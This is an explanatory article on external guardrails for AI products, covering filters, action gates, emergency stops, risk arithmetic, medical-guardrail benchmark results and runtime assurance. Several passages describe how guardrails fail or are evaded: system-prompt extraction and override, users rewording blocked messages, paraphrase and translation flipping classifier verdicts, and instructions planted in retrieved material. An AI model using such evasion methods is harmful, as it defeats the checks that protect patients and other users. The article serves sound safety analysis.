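# External guardrails in AI products: how they change risk, and how their own risks are analysed

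## What an external guardrail is

An external guardrail is a protective measure outside an AI model that checks, limits, replaces or stops what goes into the model or comes out of it. It can be a second program, a mechanical limit, a switch, or a person whose approval the product needs. Companies fit guardrails to chatbots, robots and medical software because a model learns its behaviour from data and will sometimes produce wrong or dangerous output on inputs that nobody could have listed beforehand. Similar safeguards, such as safety valves on boilers, existed long before AI.

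A hypothetical hospital assistant answers patients' questions about their medicines. When a patient types a question into the hospital's app, a classifier, a small program that sorts text into categories, first gives it a danger score. If the score is below a set threshold, the question goes to a language model, which writes the answer. If the score is above the threshold, the question goes to a nurse, and the patient sees a message that a nurse will reply.

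The language model and the software immediately around it form the **AI component**, the part that makes the product's function possible. Some engineers call it the enabling component. The classifier and its routing rule form the **external guardrail**, or guardrail for short.

A **hazard** is a state of the product that can lead to harm. For this assistant, the most obvious hazard is a wrong dose instruction on a patient's screen. At that point nobody has been harmed, and the patient might still call a pharmacist. **Risk** combines how likely a harm is with how severe it is. Wrong advice about a vitamin and wrong advice about a blood thinner may be equally common but carry very different risks.

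A **demand** is an occasion on which the guardrail should act. For example, a patient writes that she took her blood thinner twice this morning and asks whether to skip the evening tablet. Her question is a demand whatever score the classifier gives it. If the classifier lets it through to the model, that is a **miss**. If the classifier sends the nurse a question from someone who only wants to know what "overdose" means in a leaflet, that is a **false alarm**. The **fallback** is what the product does once the guardrail has acted, which here is to hand the question to the nurse.

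Suppose the invented assistant receives 10,000 questions in a month, of which 200 are dangerous. The classifier sends 188 of those to the nurse and misses 12, a miss rate of 6%. It also sends her 490 of the 9,800 harmless questions, a false alarm rate of 5%. Almost three quarters of the 678 questions she has to answer are false alarms, even though both rates look tolerable, because harmless questions are so much more common than dangerous ones.

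*No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) puts misses into a formula for guardrails that check a model's outputs:

$$\mathbb{P}\left(\pi(y') = 1 \mid y' \in \mathcal{Y}_{\text{harmful}}\right)$$

Here $y'$ is an output, $\mathcal{Y}_{\text{harmful}}$ is the set of harmful outputs, and $\pi(y') = 1$ means that the guardrail's check accepts the output. The paper calls this quantity residual risk and describes it in words as the probability that harmful content is generated and then accepted. The formula instead gives the probability that the guardrail accepts an output that is already known to be harmful, which for the assistant's dangerous questions corresponds to the 6%. The verbal description also counts how often the dangerous case arises, and would correspond to 12 in 10,000, or 0.12%. Anyone comparing two guardrails needs to know which of these figures a supplier has quoted. Neither is a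 rate of harm, since the model may answer a missed question correctly.

Real products have much the same layout. *Development and evaluation of a lightweight large language model chatbot* describes Med-Pal, a chatbot for medication questions. Its developers first listed the risks, such as the chatbot giving medical advice or promoting particular drugs, and then added guardrails from a software library called llm-guard. They tried misleading prompts on Med-Pal both without and with the guardrails. The run without them is useful because developers who test only the complete product cannot tell whether a good result came from the model or from the guardrails.

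A larger example comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that smaller AI classifiers watch for requests and outputs in restricted areas of biology. When a classifier detects one, the system passes the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability, so the fallback here is another AI. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It expected and accepted many false alarms because it judged that a miss could be catastrophic. In August 2026, after rewriting the rules for what the classifier should catch and retraining it, the company reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its tests. It gave no matching figure for misses, saying only that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research.

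The same case shows that someone has to decide what counts as a demand. A toxicologist's legitimate research question is still routed to Opus 5, as Anthropic intends. By Anthropic's definition, the classifier has worked correctly, even if the toxicologist sees it as a mistake.

### The main kinds

An input filter checks input before it reaches the model. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a filter that rejects a question about making explosives, so the model never receives it. Input can include more than the user's message. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks on Fable 5 also cover web search results, files and the model's stored memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block.

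An output filter checks the model's answer before the user sees it. If the answer is harmful, the filter can replace it with a fixed safe reply, as *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* describes. The invented hospital could add a filter that blocks any answer containing a dose above the maximum in the hospital's drug list.

Some AI products include agents, which are models that use other software to act, for instance by changing a record or sending a payment. A gate on actions checks each action an agent proposes before it is carried out. The check may be a plain rule in code, such as a ceiling on refunds. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) calls such rules symbolic guardrails and argues that developers overlook them. It found that they eliminate a large class of violations without making agents less useful, but acknowledges that some requirements still need a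 model's judgement. *EMBGuard* (2026) is a gate for robots that uses a model's judgement. At each step it receives the robot's proposed action and a camera image from just before the action. It classifies the action as risky or not, and names the hazard if there is one.

A physical or programmed limit works without judging content. For example, a no-fly boundary keeps a drone out of an airport's airspace whatever route the AI component has planned. But the boundary relies on the drone's position fix, so even this simple guardrail has an input that can be wrong.

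An independent emergency stop has its own path to a safe state. The red button beside a factory robot cuts power to the motors through a separate circuit, which the robot's software cannot override. But stopping is a good fallback only where standing still is safe. Engineers speak more generally of reaching a minimal-risk state, and the University of York points out that the difficulty of doing so varies widely. A self-driving car may need to keep working for a few tens of seconds while it slows and pulls over. A ship may need several days to reach port, unless it can wait in place for a rescue crew.

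The last kind is human approval. *Critical conversations*, a paper on chatbots that take a child's medical history in intensive care, suggests that the chatbot should perhaps not give families a diagnosis until the medical team has reviewed it. The team might use an authorisation code to unlock the chatbot's diagnostic suggestions. Constantin (2026) reported in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that Utah, by contrast, lets a chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor, and that the state's medical board wants the pilot halted.

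### Two gates for a robot

Most products need more than one of these, and deciding where to put them is a design problem in itself. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) address this problem for robots that run on foundation models (large models with broad general training). They start by noting that a filter that prevents collisions cannot work out that handing someone a knife is dangerous in a particular situation, while a language model might work that out but is too slow to prevent a collision.

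Their design therefore has two gates, fed by a monitoring layer that observes the robot's perception, plans and control commands and estimates risk. The decision gate blocks any plan whose risk exceeds a threshold and makes the robot plan again or ask the user what they meant. The action gate receives the low-level commands on their way to the motors and changes them where necessary, for instance by bending a path away from an obstacle or replacing a command with one from a set of safe commands. It applies to approved plans too, because a plan that was sensible when approved can become unsafe seconds later if the robot drifts off its path or touches something unexpected.

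Two strict gates can interfere with each other. In one of the paper's scenarios, a household robot is carrying a hot pan from the stove to the counter when a child walks towards its path. If the decision gate applies a fixed rule against hot objects near children, it rejects the plan, and the robot stops mid-movement, still holding the hot pan. Kim and colleagues would instead have the monitoring layer set a moving keep-out zone around the child, which the action gate can enforce. The zone might be 1.0 metre wide, rather than the 0.3 metres that would be enough to prevent collisions alone. The decision gate lets the plan continue as long as the action gate can guarantee that distance. The robot then slows down, goes round the child and puts the pan somewhere further away.

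The paper makes an argument about design, and the distances in its pan scenario are illustrative. It also acknowledges that a decision gate that relies on a large model may still be running while the robot is moving, so the action gate has to be able to apply cautious limits in the meantime.

### Controls inside the model

A developer can also make a product safer by changing the model itself. The usual method is further training that makes the model more likely to give the kind of answers judged better, either by people or against a written set of principles. Another is to change the cost function, the quantity that a system is designed to minimise during training or planning. For example, the developer of a delivery robot might add a penalty for time spent close to a pedestrian.

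Such a penalty is weighed against the other terms in the function, so the planner may still take a route past the pedestrian if it saves enough time. A limit outside the planner removes that route from the options. In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) argue that training has a comparable weakness: its assurances are statistical, because any training set is a small sample of an effectively unlimited range of conversations. Kim and colleagues add that when a well-trained model does fail, nothing in the training stops its decision from reaching the motors.

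External guardrails are not better in every way. Ramnauth and colleagues describe a trade-off in which controls with wider coverage tend to have weaker enforcement. Training affects everything a model does, but only a little at a time. A content classifier catches the categories its makers labelled, but may be poor at detecting subtle harms or handling languages with little data.

Two Anthropic products illustrate the difference between external guardrails and caution trained into a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. The two products therefore share whatever caution the model acquired in training, but differ in their safeguards and in who gets access.

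### Cases near the boundary

A system prompt is text that a developer places ahead of the user's messages to tell the model how to behave. The survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) counts it as a guardrail and describes system prompts as the usual way to build one. But OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, warns developers in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* against using the system prompt as a security control and tells them to put guardrails outside the language model. In one of the document's scenarios, a system prompt forbids the model to run code. An attacker extracts the prompt, overrides it with a new input, and runs code remotely.

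OWASP's view is more useful, at least for analysing safety, because what matters is which part of the product does the checking. With a system prompt, the model has to both read the rule and apply it, so an input that makes the model fail also makes the rule fail. A system prompt can make bad answers rarer, but it is part of the AI component.

Retrieval, in which software searches a collection of trusted documents and gives the relevant passages to the model, is not a guardrail on its own. If the invented hospital used it with its approved leaflets, the answers would probably improve, but the model could still misread a leaflet or add something that is not in it, and nothing would stop that answer from reaching the patient. A program that compares the finished answer with the leaflets and blocks unsupported statements would be a guardrail. So would a rule that patients may see only sentences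 copied word for word from a leaflet. Retrieval also adds risks of its own, since the search can return the wrong passage or one in which an attacker has planted instructions.

The hardest case to classify is a second copy of the same model that checks the first copy's answers. Its position is plainly external, because it runs separately, receives the finished answer and can block it. Kim and colleagues would still exclude it, because their definition of an external guardrail rules out shared parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and shared training objectives. An engineer in telecommunications, interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), similarly wants the guardrail and the guarded AI to come from separate AI systems, much as software firms keep testers apart from developers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) is more permissive in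 the short term, proposing to adapt existing language models as guardrails until a purpose-built system, which it calls Scientist AI, can replace them.

It seems best to call the second copy an external guardrail, because it is placed where it can stop an answer, but to doubt how much protection it adds. That depends on common-cause failure, in which two parts fail for the same reason, and two copies of one model share many possible causes of failure.

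### The trouble with the word

These disputes are partly about vocabulary. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* uses "guardrails" only for mechanisms that verify an AI's outputs before they can affect the world. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) applies the word to all kinds of technical, procedural and ethical boundaries, including constraints on data at the design stage. A company that announces "guardrails" could mean an emergency stop or a policy document.

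The University of York's announcement *New white paper* (2024) introduces *AI Guardrails: concepts, models and methods*, in which John McDermid and colleagues question whether the usual talk of guardrails is over-simplistic. They look to safety engineering for more specific and detailed ways of controlling AI risks.

One might object that a mountain crash barrier meets every car that leaves the road without having to detect it, whereas the hospital's classifier must first recognise a dangerous question and will sometimes fail to.

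The barrier also stands at a fixed edge, but what counts as dangerous in a conversation depends on context. Whether a question about ibuprofen is dangerous depends on what else the patient takes, and the danger may not lie in any single message. Ramnauth and colleagues stress that harm in conversation often builds up over many turns that are each acceptable alone. If a patient asks about one painkiller at six o'clock, another at eight and a third at ten, a filter that checks each message separately may flag none of them.

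A road barrier only has to stop the car, but when a guardrail in an AI product sends a patient's question to a nurse at three in the morning, the patient still needs an answer.

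## How a guardrail changes the risk of a product

Adding a guardrail makes a product safer only if the harm it prevents by stopping dangerous inputs outweighs any harm it causes by stopping harmless ones. Comparing the two requires five numbers.

Let $p$ be the share of inputs that are dangerous, and $h$ the chance that a dangerous input leads to harm without a guardrail. For most products $h$ is well below 1, because the AI component may answer correctly, and a patient who reads a wrong answer may not act on it. Without a guardrail, the expected harm per input is $ph$.

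A guardrail with miss rate $m$ lets through that share of the dangerous inputs, so harm from this source shrinks to $pmh$. It also acts on a share $f$ of the harmless inputs, which make up $1-p$ of the total. Let $b$ be the chance that a false alarm causes harm, for instance because a patient who gets no answer skips a tablet. The expected harm per input is then

$$pmh + (1-p)fb$$

The guardrail lowers total harm only if this is smaller than $ph$, which rearranges to

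$$p(1-m)h > (1-p)fb$$

The left side is the harm prevented and the right side is the harm added. Dividing both by $(1-p)f$ gives a ceiling for $b$:

$$b < h \times \frac{p(1-m)}{(1-p)f}$$

The fraction is the number of correct alarms for every false one. A guardrail that raises one correct alarm for every seven false ones makes the product safer only if a false alarm is less than a seventh as harmful as an unguarded dangerous input. If a false alarm is more harmful than that, the product is safer without the guardrail. A company can estimate the fraction by having staff review a sample of alarms, even if it has only a vague idea of $h$ and $b$.

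The formula counts all harms as equally bad. If their severity differs, an analyst can multiply $h$ and $b$ each by the severity of the harm it represents. If a wrong dose is ten times as bad as the usual result of a harmful false alarm, the ceiling for $b$ rises tenfold.

The formula also treats a correct block as the end of the danger. But the patient who took her blood thinner twice still has to decide about the evening tablet while she waits for the nurse. If waiting harms correctly blocked patients with probability $w$, the condition becomes

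$$p(1-m)(h-w) > (1-p)fb$$

When waiting is as dangerous as asking the unguarded model, the guardrail prevents no harm, however accurate it is. Each false alarm also lengthens the nurse's queue, so a higher $f$ raises both $b$ and $w$. A single total doesn't show that the patients the guardrail protects and the patients it delays are mostly different people.

### A benchmark of dangerous medical questions

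*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured both error rates of guardrails on medical questions. Its benchmark, MedHarm, has 1,100 high-risk queries, 110 in each of ten categories that include covert poisoning, deliberate overdose and lethal drug interactions. Language models drafted the queries, and people with a medical background removed the implausible or blatant ones and rewrote the rest. About 40% are disguised as professional requests, for example with a claim that the answer is for a toxicology report. To count false alarms, the researchers added 1,000 benign questions from US medical licensing exams. They ran each guardrail as an input filter that returned a standard refusal when it blocked a query.

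Llama Guard 3 1B, a small open classifier from Meta, blocked 1,085 of the dangerous queries (98.6%) and 74 of the benign ones (7.4%). One of the benign queries it blocked was about which drugs relieve breathing distress in palliative care. OpenAI's moderation service blocked 2 benign queries (0.2%) but only 506 of the dangerous ones (46.0%). The paper's appendix gives slightly lower false alarm rates, 6.4% for Llama Guard and 0.1% for OpenAI's service. Li and colleagues also tested Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma, but the percentages they print for those two do not match the counts beside them.

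The researchers then had another model, GPT-5-mini, grade the answers that reached the user. On a sample of 200, its judgments of whether an answer was unsafe matched human labels 91% of the time. Without a guardrail, the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the dangerous queries. It scored 96.2 out of 100 for safe helpfulness, which means withholding the dangerous details while still offering sound guidance, such as advice to see a doctor. With Llama Guard in front of it, unsafe answers fell to 0.1%, but safe helpfulness fell to 1.3. The guardrail had replaced almost every careful refusal with one that offered no guidance, which Li and colleagues call mechanical blocking.

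Much of that drop comes from the set-up, since a bare refusal scores zero for safe helpfulness and Llama Guard blocked nearly everything. The same classifier should score higher with a better fallback, such as a message with a poisons helpline number. A curt refusal matters little when the user is a would-be poisoner, but someone thinking about an overdose may have lost an answer that pointed to help.

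### Choosing between two guardrails

Suppose the invented hospital assistant now receives 100,000 messages a year, that 1% of them are dangerous, and that 2% of the dangerous ones lead to harm if there is no guardrail. The 1,000 dangerous messages would then cause 20 harms a year. The hospital is choosing between Llama Guard and the OpenAI service, and for now it accepts their MedHarm rates as given.

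| | No guardrail | Llama Guard | OpenAI moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous messages that get through | 1,000 | 14 | 540 |
| Harmless messages blocked | 0 | 7,326 | 198 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | – | 12% | 70% |
| Expected harms from dangerous messages | 20 | 0.3 | 10.8 |
| Guardrail reduces harm only if $b$ is below | – | 1 in 370 | 1 in 22 |

Llama Guard prevents 19.7 of the 20 expected harms, against 9.2 for the OpenAI service, so a buyer who looked only at misses would choose it. But it also raises 7,326 false alarms. If more than about one in 370 of those false alarms harms a patient, the hospital would be better off with no guardrail.

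Llama Guard prevents 10.5 more harms a year than the OpenAI service but raises 7,128 more false alarms, so it leads to fewer harms overall only if $b$ is below about 1 in 680. If one false alarm in 1,000 causes harm, the expected total is 7.6 harms a year with Llama Guard and 11.0 with the OpenAI service. At one in 500, Llama Guard has the higher total, 14.9 against 11.2. At one in 200, its expected total is 37 harms a year, almost twice as many as with no guardrail.

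The choice therefore depends on $b$, which no benchmark measures because it varies between hospitals. A false alarm does almost no damage if the question was whether to take a tablet with food and a nurse replies within ten minutes, but the result could be serious if the question was about an asthma inhaler and nobody replies until morning. Llama Guard would send the nurses about 23 messages a day, and the OpenAI service fewer than two. A hospital with enough nurses on duty at night might therefore be right to pick Llama Guard, while one with a single nurse might be better off with the less sensitive OpenAI service.

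Delay after correct alarms can also lower the ceiling on $b$. If waiting for the nurse harms one in 200 correctly blocked patients, the ceiling for Llama Guard falls from 1 in 370 to about 1 in 500.

### When danger is rare

The share of dangerous inputs, $p$, is the base rate, and it changes the result even if the guardrail stays the same. The nurse's queue in the earlier example was mostly false alarms because the base rate was low. Psychologists call overlooking this effect the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that monitor AI agents, puts the share of malicious queries in real use at roughly 8%. At that rate, if a detector judges 90% of malicious and 90% of benign queries correctly, more than half of its flags are still false alarms.

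Many dangers are far rarer than 8%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The company compared its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It accepted some false alarms in order to find a useful share of the relevant conversations.

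The MedHarm rates show how steep the effect is. The table keeps $h$ at 2% and changes only the base rate.

| Share of dangerous messages | Llama Guard: alarms correct | Llama Guard: ceiling for $b$ | OpenAI moderation: alarms correct | OpenAI moderation: ceiling for $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 54% | 1 in 43 | 95% | 1 in 2.5 |
| 1% | 12% | 1 in 370 | 70% | 1 in 22 |
| 0.05% | 0.7% | 1 in 7,500 | 10% | 1 in 430 |

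A guardrail that suits a poisons helpline, where many callers are in danger, could do more harm than good in an app where most people ask about side effects.

*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used real clinical messages to test a guardrail that checks AI-drafted replies to patients for errors. When the guardrail had to name the specific type of error, it correctly raised no flag in 97.9% of the cases where physicians had found no such error. But only 59 of its 134 flags (44%) matched the physicians' labels, because any one type of error is uncommon.

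When danger is rare, reducing false alarms usually does more good than reducing misses. In the hospital example with 1% dangerous messages, halving Llama Guard's miss rate would catch 7 more dangerous messages a year, while halving its false alarm rate would prevent 3,663 harmless ones from being flagged. Low false alarm rates are possible, at least for a narrow target. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new Anthropic guardrail, run on real traffic without being allowed to act, flagged 0.05% of that traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. Even if every flag had been false, that would be 50 false alarms in 100,000 exchanges. But this guardrail is designed to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which patients' medication questions seldom resemble.

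Rarity also makes the miss rate hard to measure. *CG-Probes* (2026) describes guardrails for patients' search queries at a Czech cancer centre. The search logs contained so few urgent queries that the researchers had to generate most of their test cases. In the two most urgent categories, about 65% and 97% of the queries were synthetic. A miss rate from such a test measures how well the guardrail recognises what the researchers think an emergency query looks like, which may differ from what patients write in a real emergency.

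### Why test results may not hold in use

The hospital's figures use rates from a test it did not run, on questions unlike its patients' messages. Most of MedHarm's dangerous queries are requests for help with hurting someone, whereas the patient who doubled her blood thinner wants to stay safe, and nothing in her message sounds malicious. The benign questions are exam questions for doctors, which do not read like messages from worried patients. The 0.2% false alarm rate for the OpenAI service comes from only two blocked questions, so one more or one fewer would change it by half.

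The same guardrail can perform very differently on another test. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) assembled 32,460 samples in 15 unsafe categories. Llama Guard 3 1B, which caught 98.6% of MedHarm's dangerous queries, classified only 45% of the paper's test samples correctly, and the paper's figures imply that it caught only about 15% of the unsafe ones. The two tests define "unsafe" differently, and Mo and colleagues include breaches of rules for AI agents, which a content filter can't be expected to recognise. But a hospital would also define a dangerous question differently from either test.

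Further training helps, but some of the improvement is limited to material like the training data. Mo and colleagues trained several guardrails on most of their sources and tested them on two they had held back. They report F1, which combines the share of unsafe items caught with the share of alarms that are correct. F1 fell from 90.5 on familiar sources to 66.1 on the new ones for the larger Llama Guard 3 8B, and from 91.3 to 36.9 for Qwen3Guard-8B. Some of this drop may be a base-rate effect, because F1 also falls when unsafe items make up less of the test. The share of samples classified correctly fell much less, from 88% to 85% for Llama Guard and from 89% to 81% for Qwen3Guard.

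*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports misses and false alarms separately. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 15% of one curated set of violations and 46% of a set of attacks that hide instructions in the material an AI agent reads. Its false alarm rate was almost the same on both, at 9% and 10%. Users notice when a guardrail blocks them for no reason, so a company that judges its guardrail by complaints could overlook the much higher miss rate on the second set.

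People also change their messages after being blocked. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) describes users of the online game platform who sent a string of digits, saw the filter mask part of it, and then spelled out numbers as words. If the app tells a patient to wait for a nurse, she may innocently try a shorter or vaguer question to get an immediate answer. If each attempt had an independent 54% chance of getting past the OpenAI service, at least one of three attempts would succeed 90% of the time. Real attempts resemble one another, so the true figure would probably be lower, but the miss rate per message still understates the miss rate per patient.

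Findings differ on how much rewording affects guardrails. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, paraphrased AI answers without changing their meaning and checked whether guardrails changed their verdicts. Among the answers that Llama Guard 3 1B had confidently rated unsafe, 75% had at least one paraphrase that it rated safe. Only 0.8% of the answers it had confidently rated safe had a paraphrase that it rated unsafe. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) found much less sensitivity in guardrails for AI agents. Rewording instructions in English changed the verdicts of general-purpose guardrails at most 1.4 percentage points more often than a placebo comparison did. Translation into another language had a larger effect than rewording on every guardrail that was affected at all.

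The two studies tested different guardrails on different kinds of text and counted results differently. Pinneri and Louizos checked whether any paraphrase in a set changed the verdict, which is closer to the situation of a patient who keeps rewording a message. The effect of translation may be more worrying for a hospital, since many of its patients may not write in the language it used for testing.

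Updating a product's language model may also change the error rates of its output filter, even if the filter stays the same. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) measured how often output guardrails changed their verdicts on answers from eight language models when retrieved documents were added to the context. A guardrail's reliability depended on which model had written the answers. Answers from gemma-7b-it led to the fewest changed verdicts in two versions of Llama Guard but the most in another guardrail, GPT-oss-20B.

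Filters that read a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers into which it converts text, may be more fragile still. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect toxic comments from these numbers. When they altered the numbers by about 2%, the classifiers' score for telling toxic comments from safe ones fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. The classifiers' average confidence fell by only 14%, so a company that monitored confidence might have noticed little. But the researchers used random noise and similar changes to simulate model updates, and they acknowledge that real updates may behave differently.

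*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, recommends testing every update on a fixed set of requests and on a fresh set that differs from it. It also proposes a simple measure of change:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is what version $t$ of the product does with request $x$, such as answering it or passing it to a person, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of requests. $D_{t,t+1}$ is the share of requests that the new version handles differently. If the hospital updated its assistant and found that 3% of test questions now went to the model instead of the nurse, staff could read those questions one by one. The measure would not count a question whose answer still went straight to the patient but now gave a different dose, so the hospital would also have to check the content of the answers.

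### How much the AI component needs the guardrail

The term $h$ depends heavily on the AI component. If the component answers nearly every dangerous question safely, $h$ is low and there is little harm left for a guardrail to prevent.

In MedHarm, Li and colleagues put the same guardrails in front of different language models. The OpenAI service blocked 46% of the dangerous queries regardless of the model. It reduced the share of these queries that received unsafe answers from 61.8% to 34.0% for OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model, but left it at 1.6% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The service blocked hundreds of dangerous queries to Llama, but Llama would have handled almost all of them safely without it.

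For the models in between, the service's effect depended on more than how much harm there was to remove. If the service had caught the same proportion of the queries each model got wrong, unsafe answers would have fallen by 46% for every model. They fell by 45% for OpenBioLLM and 41% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, but by only about 10% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the small medical model Med-V1-L3B. Most of the queries that those last two models got wrong were ones the service also let through.

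The miss rate used in the formula should be the guardrail's miss rate on inputs that the AI component would get wrong, which can be much higher than its overall miss rate. Multiplying $m$ from one test by $h$ from another assumes that the guardrail and the component fail independently. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that assumption would have predicted unsafe answers to 11% of the queries, but the measured figure was 18.5%.

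A better AI component can make a useful guardrail harmful. Suppose the invented hospital uses Llama Guard, and one false alarm in 1,000 harms a patient. With the original language model, the guardrail reduces expected harms from 20 a year to 7.6. The hospital then installs a better model that lowers $h$ from 2% to 0.2%. Expected harms would now be 2 a year without a guardrail, but 7.4 with Llama Guard, nearly all of them from false alarms.

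## Whether the safety argument can rest on the guardrail alone

Companies update AI components often, and analysing the whole product again after each update is slow. One argument for skipping most of that work is that if a well-tested guardrail stands between the AI component and the world, a dangerous output must get past it to do harm. On this view, the company needs to analyse only the guardrail's safety, and can retrain or replace the AI component as it likes.

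In the York white paper on guardrails, McDermid and colleagues state that if a guardrail reliably keeps a drone inside its permitted airspace, the safety argument can rest on the guardrail. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) call this idea separation in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*. They study products in which an AI model proposes actions and a gate admits or rejects them, and ask when the assurance case can rest on the gate alone. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a product is safe enough for a stated use.

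### Simplex and runtime assurance

The argument is older than today's AI. In the 1990s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute wanted to help factories that were afraid to change their software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant that never installed a proven improvement to its process because the last attempt to modify the control code had halted production and the technician who wrote the code had left. Running the software on several computers and taking a majority vote did not solve the problem. If engineers upgraded a minority of the computers, the rest outvoted them and the upgrade had no effect, but if they upgraded the majority, a bug in the new version would bring down the system.

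The Simplex architecture pairs new software that nobody has fully verified with a simple controller that engineers trust. A monitor watches the product while it runs and hands control to the simple controller before the product reaches a dangerous state. Crenshaw (2008) describes this as a system that keeps the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. Engineers now call this general approach runtime assurance.

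Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with two programs that sort lists. Engineers can prove that bubble sort is correct, but it is slow. The other program is fast but too complicated to prove correct. It runs in an enclosure that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. When it finishes, a simple check confirms in one pass that the items are in order. If they are not, or if the fast program overruns its time limit, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The system therefore always delivers a correctly sorted list, even if the fast program is replaced by something else, such as a person sorting by hand.

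Aircraft commands are harder to check, because it may be impossible to tell whether a particular one is right. Sha's monitor instead checks whether the aircraft would still be stable after the command, which is easier. It rejects any command that might lead to instability and allows the rest, even though some may be wrong. The Boeing 777 similarly pairs complex normal flight software with a backup that uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the backup can handle.

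The sorting system is safe with any fast program because it meets four conditions. The check detects every unsorted list, the fast program can deliver its answer only through the check, bubble sort can take over before anyone uses a bad answer, and the check makes no mistakes, however many lists it processes. An AI product must meet equivalents of all four conditions before its developers can leave the AI component out of the safety analysis.

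### Recognising what is unsafe

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, distinguish guardrails that can work without AI from those that need it. A geofence, such as a drone's no-fly boundary, can work without AI because ordinary navigation and guidance systems, which engineers know how to assure, can detect a breach and override the AI component.

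A self-driving car is different because its guardrail relies, in practice, on AI perception. Engineers understand braking and friction well enough to write a trustworthy program that checks a planned manoeuvre against the positions of nearby pedestrians, but the perception system has to supply those positions. If it misses a pedestrian, even a flawless check will approve a plan to drive into her.

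In Arizona in 2018, an Uber self-driving car hit and killed a woman who was walking with a bicycle. The car's sensors had first detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but its software classified her first as a vehicle, then as "other", and later as a bicycle, and never established where she was heading. A guardrail that relied on the same perception system would have lacked her trajectory too, so it could not have checked the car's plan against it.

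The car could have a cruder guardrail that needs no AI, such as a radar that triggers the brakes when something is in the way. Engineers could assure it, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that forward collisions are not the only hazard. They cite data that sort 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories. Using emergency braking for every danger is also unattractive. A company may do better to change the product so that a simple guardrail is enough. For example, a shuttle bus on its own closed track does not need sophisticated perception.

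The invented hospital assistant has both kinds of guardrail. The filter for excessive doses needs little more than a table and some arithmetic. The classifier needs AI to interpret language, so an assurance case that rests on the classifier has to show that this second AI can be trusted.

Signs of harm sometimes appear too late for a guardrail to use. Patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, need repeated decisions about fluids and about drugs that raise blood pressure. If an AI component recommends a poor dose, the damage may show only hours or days later, and doctors may still be unsure whether the dose or the illness caused it. To prevent the harm, a guardrail would have to judge the dose in advance, which requires knowing what the patient needs. If a simple rule could determine that, the hospital would hardly need the AI component. The hospital can still cap the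 dose or limit how much it may change from one recommendation to the next. These limits stop extreme errors, but they don't catch a moderate dose that is wrong for the patient.

### Two mathematical limits

For some policies, no guardrail can be right every time. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves this for guardrails that check a language model's outputs. The paper treats a policy as a set $B$ of forbidden outputs. An exact guardrail blocks everything in $B$ and passes everything else. The paper assumes that the model can produce any finite string of text, and shows that an exact guardrail exists if and only if $B$ is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finishes and correctly reports whether a given output is forbidden.

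A guardrail that never errs would be an algorithm that decides the policy, so an undecidable policy cannot have one. Any guardrail for such a policy makes infinitely many errors. If it were wrong about only finitely many outputs, a programmer could list those outputs and reverse its verdict on each, and the corrected program would decide the policy, which is impossible. A guardrail that blocks every output forbidden by such a policy must therefore also block infinitely many permitted ones.

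A program can check for banned phrases by searching for them, but whether a computer program would do something harmful is undecidable in general. Suppose an AI agent in a hospital writes a script that runs a long calculation and deletes patient records if the calculation ever finishes. To judge the script from its text, a guardrail has to determine whether the calculation finishes, and no algorithm can do that for every possible script.

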